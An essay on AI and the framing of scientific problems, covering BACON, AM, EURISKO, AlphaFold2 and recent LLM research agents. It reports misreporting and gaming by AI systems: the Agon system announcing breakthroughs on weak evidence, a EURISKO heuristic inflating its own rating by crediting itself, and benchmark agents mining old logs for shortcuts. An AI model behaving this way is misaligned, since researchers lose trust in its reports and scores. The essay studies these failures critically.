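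The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 go through a sample of the agents' written reasoning and label steps such as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence and updating a belief. In 68% of these records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and only 26% contained a revision prompted by contrary evidence. On a sample of 25 records, the automatic labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

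These figures may make the agents look somewhat worse than they are. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The rate of unused evidence was highest (82%) in routine workflows, where ignoring a reading may do no harm, and lower (60%) in tasks that required testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues also compared the agents with ideals from the philosophy of science that Dunbar's biologists probably would not have met either.

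A more controlled test changes the data and checks whether the answer changes with it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026) gave agents three versions of biological data: with the evidence for the correct answer intact, removed, or reversed. When the researchers only shuffled the data and renamed the genes, the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, the same rate as in repeat runs on the original data. But when the evidence was removed, the agents that used Claude still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Their answers often stayed the same even when the evidence was reversed.

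The agents often noticed that the evidence had changed but kept their original answer. They may have remembered the published finding or guessed it from background knowledge. A human expert might also trust the literature over one odd data set, though she should then report the conflict. The test covered only 22 tasks with Claude, but it separates noticing a mismatch from acting on it more clearly than the records of reasoning do.

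*Agon* (2026), an account of an autonomous research system by its builders, reports that the system explained away bad results with plausible stories and announced breakthroughs on weak evidence. In one case, a measure of training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and the system reported that the model was learning, although the model had not succeeded at its task once. Yet the component that refined research ideas accepted every criticism from an automated reviewer without checking whether the evidence supported it.

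### A missing ability, or training to answer

Developers mostly train models on questions that have answers, and reward the models for giving those answers. A model trained this way might detect a flaw in a question and still answer it, like a student who suspects a misprint in an exam and works out what the examiner must have meant. If this explains the failures, different instructions should make models point out flaws much more often.

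Instructing a model to follow a procedure sometimes helps. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work, moving from hypotheses to tests and evidence, but never stated a belief and updated it. When the researchers imposed a protocol that required those steps, the agent tied every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence. This shows that the agent could follow the procedure, but not that its new beliefs were right. On the planning problems in *QuestBench*, an instruction to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 8% to 34% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24% to 16%.

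Training that makes models better at solving problems can also make them worse at recognising when there is no proper problem to solve. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would abstain from answering questions that had false premises, lacked necessary facts or were unanswerable for other reasons. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, while a carefully written instruction improved it.

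The best evidence for a missing ability comes from an experiment in which Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. In routine workflows, the first one or two steps were enough to improve the results. In identifying unknown substances and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. If they had known how to weigh evidence and only needed prompting, the opening steps should have helped more. But the agents received examples rather than instructions to look for conflicts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they have the ability and need to be told to use it.

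Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, trace the problem to another gap in the published record, the lack of accounts of how researchers came to abandon a hypothesis. (Two of them also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues.) They cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li, in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them give up a hypothesis. They also discuss Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern with a symmetry that accepted theory ruled out. His colleagues were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after his discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded his result. It might have, but Shechtman had learned the same theory as his critics, so knowing the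 consensus doesn't by itself stop someone from taking an anomaly seriously.

Being trained to answer probably explains much of models' trouble with flawed questions, since instructions can improve their performance and training on solving problems can reduce it. The evidence on conflicting data is more mixed, and most of it comes from older models. In both cases, noticing that something is wrong looks easier to train than choosing a worthwhile question. A developer can automatically remove a fact from a problem or reverse a data set, reward the model for catching the change, and penalise false alarms on the intact version. Bruner and Postman's students also improved with practice, after only two or three trick cards. But this training relies on a developer who knows which data sets are faulty, and astronomers studying the moon and Mercury had no such answer key. Training on planted anomalies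 could teach a model to report mismatches without teaching it which ones deserve years of work.

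## Choosing concepts and a representation

Someone who has noticed that a result does not fit still has to choose terms to describe it in. That choice can determine how hard the rest of the work is, as a puzzle about a chessboard shows.

Cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, so that 62 squares remain. A domino covers two neighbouring squares. Can 31 dominoes cover the board?

Most people start by laying dominoes. Every attempt fails, but there are far too many layouts to try by hand, so these failures don't prove that the task is impossible. The proof uses the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one square of each colour. No layout can work, because 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each colour.

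Someone laying dominoes has to keep track of where each one is. The colour argument uses only two numbers, 32 and 30, and a person who thinks of counting colours has almost nothing left to solve.

### How people find the colour argument

Psychologists call this an insight problem because the answer seems to arrive all at once. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, theories that treat problem solving as search had made little progress in explaining insight, though a 1990 study of the chessboard problem by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon was one exception.

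Kaplan and Simon gave people different versions of the board, some blank, some with ordinary colours, and some with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. People with the bread-and-butter board tended to find the argument soonest, and those with the blank board took longest. People expect a chessboard to have two colours, so the colours are easy to ignore. The words are unusual enough to attract attention, and they suggest pairs.

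According to Kaplan and Simon, people first search among domino layouts and then, after enough failures, search for another way to describe the board. The most useful heuristic was to look for what stayed the same across failures. For example, whenever someone manages to place 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are the same colour.

Choosing a representation can therefore also be a search, with a generator and a test like those in Simon's reply to Polanyi. The solver considers features of the board and keeps one that explains the failures. This is easiest when the useful feature is already visible. People given the blank board had to think of the colouring themselves. Scientists are often in the same position, because nobody has yet recorded the feature that matters.

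### BACON and the planets

From 1978 onwards, Simon, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow developed BACON, a series of programs that looked for laws in tables of numbers. One of the laws it rediscovered was Kepler's third, published in 1619, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. The program needed only three rules:

- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
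- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
- If a quantity stays constant, within a margin for error, report it as a law.

The table applies these rules to modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew. D is the distance, counting the Earth's as 1, and P is the period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
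| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program calculates their ratio, D/P.
2. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those and gets D³/P².
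4. D³/P² is the same for every planet, so the program reports it as a law: the cube of the distance is proportional to the square of the period.

None of the rules mentions planets, and the program never tries a formula at random. The first version had an easier task, however. The philosopher Albrecht Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that its creators gave it three imaginary planets, at distances of 1, 4 and 9 with periods of 1, 8 and 27, and admitted that they had contrived the numbers to fit the law. A later version, BACON.3, found the law from figures for the real planets.

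*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (Qin and Simon, 1989) tested whether people could do the same. Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers represented, asked for a law that summarised them, and tape-recorded the attempts. Four people found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched among possible formulas, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

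Kepler published his first two laws in 1609 and did not find the third until 1618. The four subjects who found it were presumably not better mathematicians than he was, but they were given two columns of numbers and asked for a law connecting them. Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare, and he also spent years trying to fit the planets to regular solids and musical harmonies. Ten of the 14 subjects failed to find the law even when given the right columns, so choosing the variables was not the only difficulty.

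### Who chose the columns?

The philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter turned this into a general objection in 1992. According to Battleday and Gershman's account in *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024), the three argued that discovery programs succeed because their programmers already know the answer. The programmers include only relevant data and arrange them so that the program's rules will extract the right law. The program never has to work out where the basic concepts come from or whether they are the right ones.

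BACON's work on refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another, fits the objection well. The law of refraction states that the sine of the incoming angle divided by the sine of the outgoing angle is constant for a given pair of materials. BACON's creators wrote that they had "simply told the system to examine the sines". They gave a later version the lengths of two sides of a triangle instead, but Heeffer observes that the ratio of those sides is the sine.

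The historical data would have caused a different problem. For centuries the standard figures on refraction were Ptolemy's, from the second century. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, his table gives outgoing angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees. These rise by 7.5, 7 and then 6.5 degrees, so each step is exactly half a degree smaller than the last. Real measurements are rarely so neat, and Ptolemy or a later editor probably adjusted them to fit the pattern. Heeffer found that a simple quadratic formula fits the table perfectly, so a program searching this data for a simple law could have found the wrong one. Somebody has to decide which data to trust as well as which variables to use.

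In BACON's defence, its creators didn't claim it did everything a scientist does. They guessed that finding laws in data might take 1% to 10% of a scientist's time. Their limited claim is sensible, but it leaves most of the work of science unexplained.

A better reply is that BACON could add variables of its own. If you mix 100 grams of water at 20 degrees with 100 grams of mercury at 80, they settle at about 22 degrees instead of the average, 50. The masses and temperatures can't account for this, so the result must depend on what the substances are. In such cases BACON assigned each substance a number and checked whether the same numbers worked in other experiments. Here the numbers are specific heats, a variable the programmers had not supplied.

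In *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, Bradshaw, Langley and Simon also described a way to reach this law, known as Black's law, with more help from theory. The theory separates quantities that add up when samples are combined, such as mass, from those that don't, such as temperature, and assumes that something is conserved. This narrows the search, but the programmers had to provide the theory. BACON could add a missing concept to an existing set, which falls well short of replacing the whole set.

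Human scientists inherit variables too. Kepler used Tycho Brahe's measurements, and centuries of astronomy had already made distance and period familiar ideas. The objection shows that BACON's successes are not evidence of skill at framing, but it leaves open whether a machine with a wider choice of data would frame problems well.

### The "easy" and "hard" problems

Battleday and Gershman extend the objection to modern AI. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist has specified an input, an output and a way to score the output, and an algorithm searches for a function that scores well. They admit that this search can be very difficult. The hard problem is coming up with the specification, which involves deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it should meet. Like Simon and Nickles, they think scientists go back and forth between the two problems.

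Their first case is oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal, when heated, gives off a substance called phlogiston and turns into a powder, its calx. A 1986 program called STAHLp starts with two statements: mercury consists of calx and phlogiston, and calx consists of mercury and a gas. Combining them makes calx an ingredient of itself. STAHLp looks for the repair that changes its other statements least, and adds the gas, which is oxygen, to the mercury in the first statement.

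Most chemists on the European continent could not have made this repair, because they didn't think air could take part in chemical combinations. Antoine Lavoisier first had to include air in chemistry. He measured how much air a reaction absorbed or released, and compared the total weight of the materials before and after. The programmers had also picked their two statements from a large and inconsistent literature, which included doubtful evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight when heated.

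The second case compares AI Feynman, a 2020 program that finds formulas in tables of data, with James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism. When AI Feynman recovers Newton's law of gravitation, its table has columns for the force, two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant. Newton had to come up with the idea of such a constant and decide that no other quantities mattered.

Maxwell started from Michael Faraday's observations of magnetism and imagined a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, so he put small wheels between them, like the idle wheels between gears. He then found that the wheels could represent electric current. He kept adjusting the model until it also covered static electricity and the polarisation of light. AI Feynman has no way to change its variables like this.

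The third case is protein folding. Christian Anfinsen studied ribonuclease, a protein held in shape by four bonds that could form in 105 different combinations, only one of which works. When he broke the bonds and let them form again in a concentrated urea solution, he got an inactive mixture of combinations, but under natural conditions the protein returned to its working shape. He concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. His conclusion gave DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 its input, the sequence, and its output, the shape. AlphaFold2 cut the average error in predicted shapes from 0.3 to 0.1 nanometres.

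AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final shape without modelling how the protein folds. Battleday and Gershman regard the choice of this narrower question as part of its designers' genius, because it let them use large databases of protein sequences. The choice also made the program weaker on antibodies and on the effects of new mutations. A biologist who wanted to know *how* proteins fold might reasonably object that the designers had answered a different question. Schmid (1995) anticipated this difficulty for machines in *Creative Problem Solving and Automated Discovery*, arguing that people would accept a computer's redefinition of a problem only if they could understand the reasons for it.

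The labels "easy" and "hard" also fit the protein case poorly. Anfinsen set out his hypothesis in 1973, and from 1994 the organisers of a regular competition called CASP asked teams to predict proteins' final shapes from their sequences. AlphaFold2 succeeded in 2020. For at least 26 years, anyone could have worked on the question in the form that AlphaFold2 answered, so solving it took longer than formulating it.

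### What remains of the claim

Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024 that even the modest conceptual advances of graduate students were beyond existing AI. The AI Scientist, a system from the same year, used language models to propose and run machine-learning experiments. Battleday and Gershman thought it was arguably the first system to attempt the hard problem. But its users supplied the starting code, a dataset and the objective, and most of its ideas involved splitting up variables or adding familiar components.

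This part of their claim is much less convincing now than when they made it. A current language model, asked to study a topic, can propose a dataset, the inputs and outputs, and a measure of success. For a routine project, that meets their description of specifying a problem. They argued that a pattern-recognition system first needs guidance about which patterns are interesting or useful. A language model gets some of this guidance from the published questions in its training data, though these leave out most of the questions researchers rejected.

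Their claim about *revising* concepts has held up better. Lavoisier and Maxwell changed their terms repeatedly as they learned more. The laboratory agents described earlier rarely revised even a hypothesis, which ought to be easier than revising the concepts used to state it. Those agents ran on older models, however. Bisht and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI still succeeds mainly on problems that people have stated well. When they asked 12 frontier models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two areas of natural science, the models converged on similar ideas. Convergence is a disadvantage when progress depends on somebody trying an unpopular framework, though it is not a fault if the shared ideas are good.

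### Can better prediction produce a new framework?

Language models and most scientific AI systems learn largely by prediction. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that this makes them better at using existing concepts but doesn't lead them to new ones. One of its examples is William Farr, who found in the mid-nineteenth century that cholera killed more people in low-lying parts of London. Those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr thought the cause was bad air collecting there. A model trained on his records could have predicted which districts were in danger without identifying the water as the cause.

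Prediction could have exposed the mistake if the records had included each house's water company. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared houses in the same parts of south London that bought water from two companies. One company took its water from a polluted stretch of the Thames, and its customers had more than eight times as many cholera deaths per house as the other company's. A model would easily have detected this difference with the right data. But somebody had to think of recording the company, and Snow did so because he already suspected the water.

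The history of relativity is a harder case, because better records would not have helped at first. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a medium called the ether, but Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shorten in the direction of travel. Einstein dropped the ether and revised the concepts of space and time. As Asimov Press notes, both theories initially explained the known data about equally well. A training score based only on prediction errors would not have favoured Einstein's. Developers could also reward simplicity, but they would have to decide how to measure it, and not all physicists used to the ether found Einstein's theory simpler.

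*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets. It predicted new paths accurately. To see whether it had learned anything like Newtonian mechanics, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet. It had learned a collection of separate rules of thumb instead, and its force predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on which slice of data they used.

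*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this happened and argues that a model's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its design and training, guide which account of the planets it learns. If so, the failure is not a general limit on prediction. But the researchers who choose those assumptions already know Newton's answer, so the objection about programmers' hindsight applies again. The original experiment also used a model that had seen only orbits, so it doesn't show what a model that has read thousands of physics books can do. Kepler, too, described the orbits accurately without Newton's law.

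The AI researcher Tom Zahavy sees a different limit. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he thinks language models cannot invent a cause for which language has no template. He accepts that they can choose the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He even thinks one could probably derive general relativity if it started from Einstein's assumptions.

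Maxwell's work suggests that this requirement may be too strict. He took his idle wheels from ordinary machinery, so he had a template, though it came from outside physics theory. If scientists often build new concepts by adapting old ones, a language model has plenty of material. It would still have to choose a useful analogy and identify where the analogy fails.

### Testing models that don't know the answer

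A direct test would check whether a machine can reach a theory it has never seen. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system the knowledge available before a breakthrough, such as physics before 1905, and checking whether it can make the breakthrough independently. This is difficult with current models because they have been trained on texts about relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling models to pretend they lack later knowledge does not reliably work, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

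To make it harder for a model to recite an answer, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms and ask models to reconstruct the solution. But the person writing the puzzle has already decided what is relevant, so a good score is better evidence that a model can solve a problem than that it can frame one.

Another approach is to invent a world whose laws appear in no textbook. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes benchmarks in which agents have to find the rules of hidden simulations. In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes searched them for previous attempts instead of working out the rules from new evidence. A score on such a benchmark therefore means little unless the designers have blocked these shortcuts.

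The most ambitious approach is to train a model only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (numerical settings). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Almost all of this text was originally on paper, so software had to convert page images into text. Talkie's developers avoided the newest AI tools for this step because they can insert modern facts into old documents.

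*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and tests whether it and similar models have knowledge from after their cut-off dates. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to dated descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and also asked the models questions about the events. A correct answer about something after the cut-off suggests that modern text has leaked into the training data. The probabilities began to fall around the models' cut-off dates and were lower for later events, as expected if the cut-offs mostly work.

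Using old text partly answers the hindsight objection, because the text contains abandoned theories, such as the ether, and irrelevant measurements alongside the useful ones. A model's cut-off date determines which discoveries are suitable tests. General relativity, completed in 1915, would suit a model whose training text ends in 1913. For Talkie, a good choice would be Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation, which required a new concept but no new experiment.

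A historical model might fail such a test because it is weak at reasoning in general, having learned from far less text than the trillions of words used to train most current language models. It might also succeed only because the prompt gave too much help. Asking a 1913 model whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time already supplies the concept. A fairer prompt would describe the problem with Mercury's orbit and ask what might be wrong. Even then, the examiners would have to decide how to judge an answer that explained the orbit in terms Einstein never used.

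## Generating questions and conjectures

A machine can produce questions by filling in a template, but it is much harder to produce questions that are worth asking and possible to answer. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) wrote that scientists usually find it easier to tackle a given problem than to propose an interesting and manageable new one. He contrasted solving the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which is about crossing a river in a small boat, with inventing it. His program AM was an attempt to automate this kind of invention.

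### How AM chose what to do next

AM started with 115 simple concepts, mostly from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 heuristics. It had no concept of number and could not prove anything. Each concept was like a form with about 25 blanks, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on, and most of the blanks were empty. A task was usually an instruction to fill in or check one blank. The program kept its waiting tasks on an agenda and worked in a loop:

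1. AM takes the task with the highest priority, such as "find examples of equal lists".
2. It collects the heuristics that apply to that concept or to more general ones.
3. The heuristics fill in the blank, create new concepts or propose new tasks. Each proposed task comes with reasons, and each reason has a rating.
4. AM adds the new tasks to the agenda in order of priority and returns to step 1.

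The priority of a task came from this formula:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

The Rs are the ratings of the reasons for doing the task. A, F and C are the worth of the action, the blank and the concept. The part before the multiplication sign is at most 1.

Suppose the task is to check the examples of prime numbers, and the ratings are 100 for checking, 700 for examples and 800 for primes. These ratings combine to give 630. Four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500 give a factor of 0.648, and multiplying the two gives a priority of 408 out of 1000. A task with this priority got about 41 seconds of computing time. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess. He thought its exact form mattered little, as long as new reasons and more worthwhile concepts raised a task's priority.

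### From lists to Goldbach's conjecture

AM arrived at numbers through lists. It tested random pairs of lists for equality and found that hardly any were equal. One of its heuristics was to look for a weaker condition when a condition is rarely true, so AM weakened "equal" to "the same size". Another heuristic then converted lists of the same size into a standard form by replacing every item with the symbol T, so that any list of three items became T T T. Lenat named these strings "numbers", and joining two of them gave addition.

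AM then derived multiplication in four different ways, which raised the concept's rating. It reversed multiplication to get factorisation, and it sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. Those with exactly two are the primes. Every number AM checked could be written as a product of primes in only one way, and every even number it checked was a sum of two primes. It proposed both patterns as conjectures, which mathematicians know as the unique factorisation theorem and Goldbach's conjecture.

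AM created about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them reasonable to explore, including about two dozen significant ones, and the rest "real losers", such as the set of even primes, whose only member is 2. He counted two moments of great insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

One of the insights concerned numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. For example, 12 has six divisors, and no number below it has more than four. Lenat didn't like AM spending time on these numbers, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable. But AM's heuristics kept generating reasons to continue, and Lenat eventually developed a small theory of the numbers. He later learned that the mathematician Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. AM's crude scoring had therefore led it to pursue a topic that Lenat himself would have rejected.

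### Why AM stalled

AM depended on Lenat for more than its starting rules. In its best run, it had to prompt the user for efficient ways to calculate square roots, factorisations and divisors. The user could also interrupt and choose a different task from the top of the agenda.

AM's results also got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat described heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight", meaning they summarise what has worked before. AM could create concepts in number theory, but it could not write new heuristics suited to number theory. The original heuristics had some general use. When Lenat added points, lines, angles and triangles without any new heuristics, AM defined congruent and similar triangles.

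Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, identified a more specific fault after partly rebuilding AM. He argued that a discovery program must be able to use its own products as raw material. The heuristic that turned lists into strings of Ts could not do this, because it recognised only a few fixed ways of altering a list and the strings it produced had no further structure for it to work on. AM therefore used it only once. Haase also objected that AM had produced only tokens, and that Lenat connected them to the idea of number when he named them.

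Critics also doubted that the published account explained AM's success. In a 1984 paper, *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM's impressive behaviour had distracted people from how obscure its techniques were. They found discrepancies between the general claims about AM and the program's details, and some of its steps seemed to rely on special-purpose rules. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because follow-up studies had not established why it succeeded and failed.

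In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown blamed AM's limits on its inability to discover powerful heuristics for the new fields it opened up. They also credited much of its early success to its representation. AM stored concepts as short programs in Lisp, whose basic operations are close to those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat's choice of language had made good concepts common among the candidates, although he had not supplied AM's discoveries himself.

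Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a successor that could learn new heuristics as well as new concepts. One of the heuristics it created earned a very high rating by adding its own name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries. A score for interestingness can therefore reward something unrelated to interest. The same risk applies to models that propose their own training tasks.

### Filters for conjectures

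Lenat's thesis quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that an inventor's true work is choosing among possible combinations. Poincaré believed the rules for choosing were "felt rather than formulated" and doubted that anyone could apply them mechanically. Two later programs were designed to make such choices mechanically, using explicit filters.

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, developed Graffiti in the 1980s, a program that made conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It calculated properties of the graphs in its collection and proposed inequalities between those properties. Its best-known filter kept a conjecture only if it was true of every graph in the collection and, for at least one graph, gave a tighter limit than all the conjectures already on the list.

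Suppose the list already includes the statement that the average distance between points is no more than the greatest distance. A new conjecture is that the average distance is no more than the independence number, which is the largest number of points you can pick with no two joined. In a row of four points, the greatest distance is 3 and the independence number is 2. The new conjecture gives a tighter limit for this graph, so the program keeps it if it holds for all the other graphs. The program drops "no more than the greatest distance plus one", which is true but never gives a tighter limit. Graffiti actually made the conjecture about the independence number, and Fan Chung proved it in 1988.

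This filter removes repetition without defining what is interesting, but it can't be used to judge whether average distances are worth studying. Fajtlowicz chose the properties, and he and other mathematicians decided which conjectures to work on.

Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, also invented concepts. It combined existing concepts using a small set of general rules and compared the examples of the results. If two concepts had the same examples, HR conjectured that they were equivalent. If a concept had no examples, HR conjectured that none existed. It passed conjectures in algebra to a theorem prover and to a program that searched for counterexamples. It scored concepts on qualities such as simplicity and novelty, and could treat a theorem as less interesting if the proof was very easy.

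One of HR's inventions was the refactorable number, a number divisible by the count of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. Colton proved several results about these numbers and then discovered that two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990. As with AM and Ramanujan, the rediscovery is evidence that the program's criteria partly match what people find interesting. It also shows that an idea new to a program and its author may already be known in mathematics.

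### Asking a language model for research problems

Language models can propose conjectures in almost any field without a hand-built set of concepts, but their output still needs filtering. In *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (2024), models proposed conjectures in group theory and wrote code to test them in GAP, a computer algebra system. They produced some original but simple conjectures, along with many duplicates and a lot of code that did not run. Tests in GAP can rule out false conjectures but not uninteresting ones.

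In *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, Chen and Jiang (2026) had one model propose problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces, and explain why each was good. A second model criticised each problem, and the first revised it until the second approved. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Chen and Jiang supplied 200 research directions and asked for five problems on each. They reported 665 problems and found that many were unknown to experts and had "unique research value".

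They also set the standard of quality. They told both models that a good problem shows foresight, connects different fields and is simple to state, and their examples included the Riemann hypothesis and the Poincaré conjecture. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the successor to The AI Scientist, which was told to propose ideas that resemble "exciting grant proposals", start from a simple and elegant question, and could lead to papers at top conferences. In both cases people described what they wanted in general terms, and the model had to work out what would satisfy the description.

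One of the two problems Chen and Jiang print shows how hard the checking is. It concerns exotic spheres, which have the same topology as ordinary spheres but are not equivalent to them for the purposes of calculus. Certain infinite spaces that never curve like a saddle have a finite core called a soul. The problem is to determine which exotic spheres can be souls, restated as whether any can. Chen and Jiang knew of nobody who had studied it.

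The restated version, however, has an easy answer. In 1974 Detlef Gromoll and Wolfgang Meyer found a seven-dimensional exotic sphere that never curves like a saddle. Extending this sphere along a straight line, as you would extend a circle to make a cylinder, produces a space whose soul is the sphere. Determining which exotic spheres can be souls may still be a good research problem, but neither the critic model nor the human check removed the easy version.

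Chen and Jiang found the problems "not so exciting" and noted that none resembled the Poincaré conjecture. Almost no human mathematician has posed such a problem either, so a fairer comparison would mix the 665 problems with ones posed by working geometers and ask experts to rate them all without knowing the source. Chen and Jiang did not do this, and they don't report how many problems passed their human check.

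### Questions that people have already asked

Other systems avoid the difficulty by starting from questions in the literature. *Bolzano* (2026) describes one that reads mathematics and computer science papers, extracts the open problems they state, and tries to solve them. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar approach in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. Scripts rank papers, and agents look for serious questions that are specific enough to attempt without help.

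These systems select questions more than they originate them. A mathematician has already chosen the concepts, stated the problem and judged it worth publishing. Selecting from such problems is a sensible way to get useful results, but a system that favours problems it can attempt alone may miss important questions that are still vague.

### What one sentence of instruction changed

In Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person set the research area in one or two sentences, and an agent had to propose questions, choose one, carry out the study and write a paper. Fujimura reported all the runs instead of selecting the best.

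He developed the system over 13 runs, changing the instructions between them. The table shows five of these runs.

| Run | What the instructions said about the area | Main subjects of the candidate questions | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Mathematics (2 of 2) | A version of the birthday problem |
| 4 | Computer science; problems of the "AI era" welcome | AI and tools for AI agents (9 of 16) | Errors in coding agents' editing tools |
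| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future research agents | AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check welcome results less carefully |
| 9 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
| 11 | Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring chemicals in drinking water |

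The clearest comparison is between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model and environment. In run 10, nine of the 15 candidates concerned computer systems and none concerned society. For run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added one sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the 15 candidates concerned such problems. He changed other instructions too, so this was not a controlled experiment, and he never tested removing the restriction without adding the hint. Human researchers also respond to such hints. For example, a funding agency that announces money for water research will receive proposals about water.

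The agents also picked up topics from their surroundings. In run 10, seven of the candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which resembled the limits the instructions placed on the agent's own computer use. In run 13, which used Japanese instructions and a different model, 14 of the 15 candidates involved Japanese institutions and data.

For the five reported runs, Fujimura fixed the instructions and used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol as the researcher. The agent first wrote down three obvious questions. It then listed at least six technologies that had become possible around 2024 or later, looked for people outside computer science whom they might help, and wrote at least 12 more questions. It had to check each one against six points:

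- Does the study really need the new technology?
- Has anyone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the problem?
- Does the answer simply follow from the definitions or from how the data were produced?
- Can public data show whether the AI's judgements are correct?
- Can the agent actually use the technology or its published outputs?
- Which decision would each possible answer change, and in which direction?

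The agent scored its candidates, had another model critique the top five once, and then made its choice. Nothing forced it to apply the checks strictly. In one run, it kept a question about weather forecasts even though it noted that the mathematics could have been studied before 2024.

### Seventy-seven candidates and a few datasets

The five runs produced 77 candidate questions in nine fields, including health, energy and cultural heritage. Choosing a question took between 33 and 72 minutes. All five runs ended in a complete paper, and none needed research advice from a person.

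There was less variety than the number might lead readers to expect. Although no run had access to another, all five listed AlphaEarth, a dataset that summarises satellite images as sets of numbers, and four of the five chosen studies used it. All five runs also listed the same AI weather model, and each run's first obvious question was about heat. The last two studies both used the US National Wetlands Inventory. Fujimura attributes some of this overlap to his procedure, because few recent technologies have both public outputs and public data to check them against.

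*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) reports similar convergence among AI agents that independently proposed questions for a physics laboratory. Another agent acted as principal investigator and could reject whole batches of proposals. The same unsuccessful ideas accounted for 52 of 56 proposals. After the system excluded those ideas, nine new proposals covered seven new directions. Some of the convergence may arise because each agent starts from scratch, whereas human researchers can read what others have tried.

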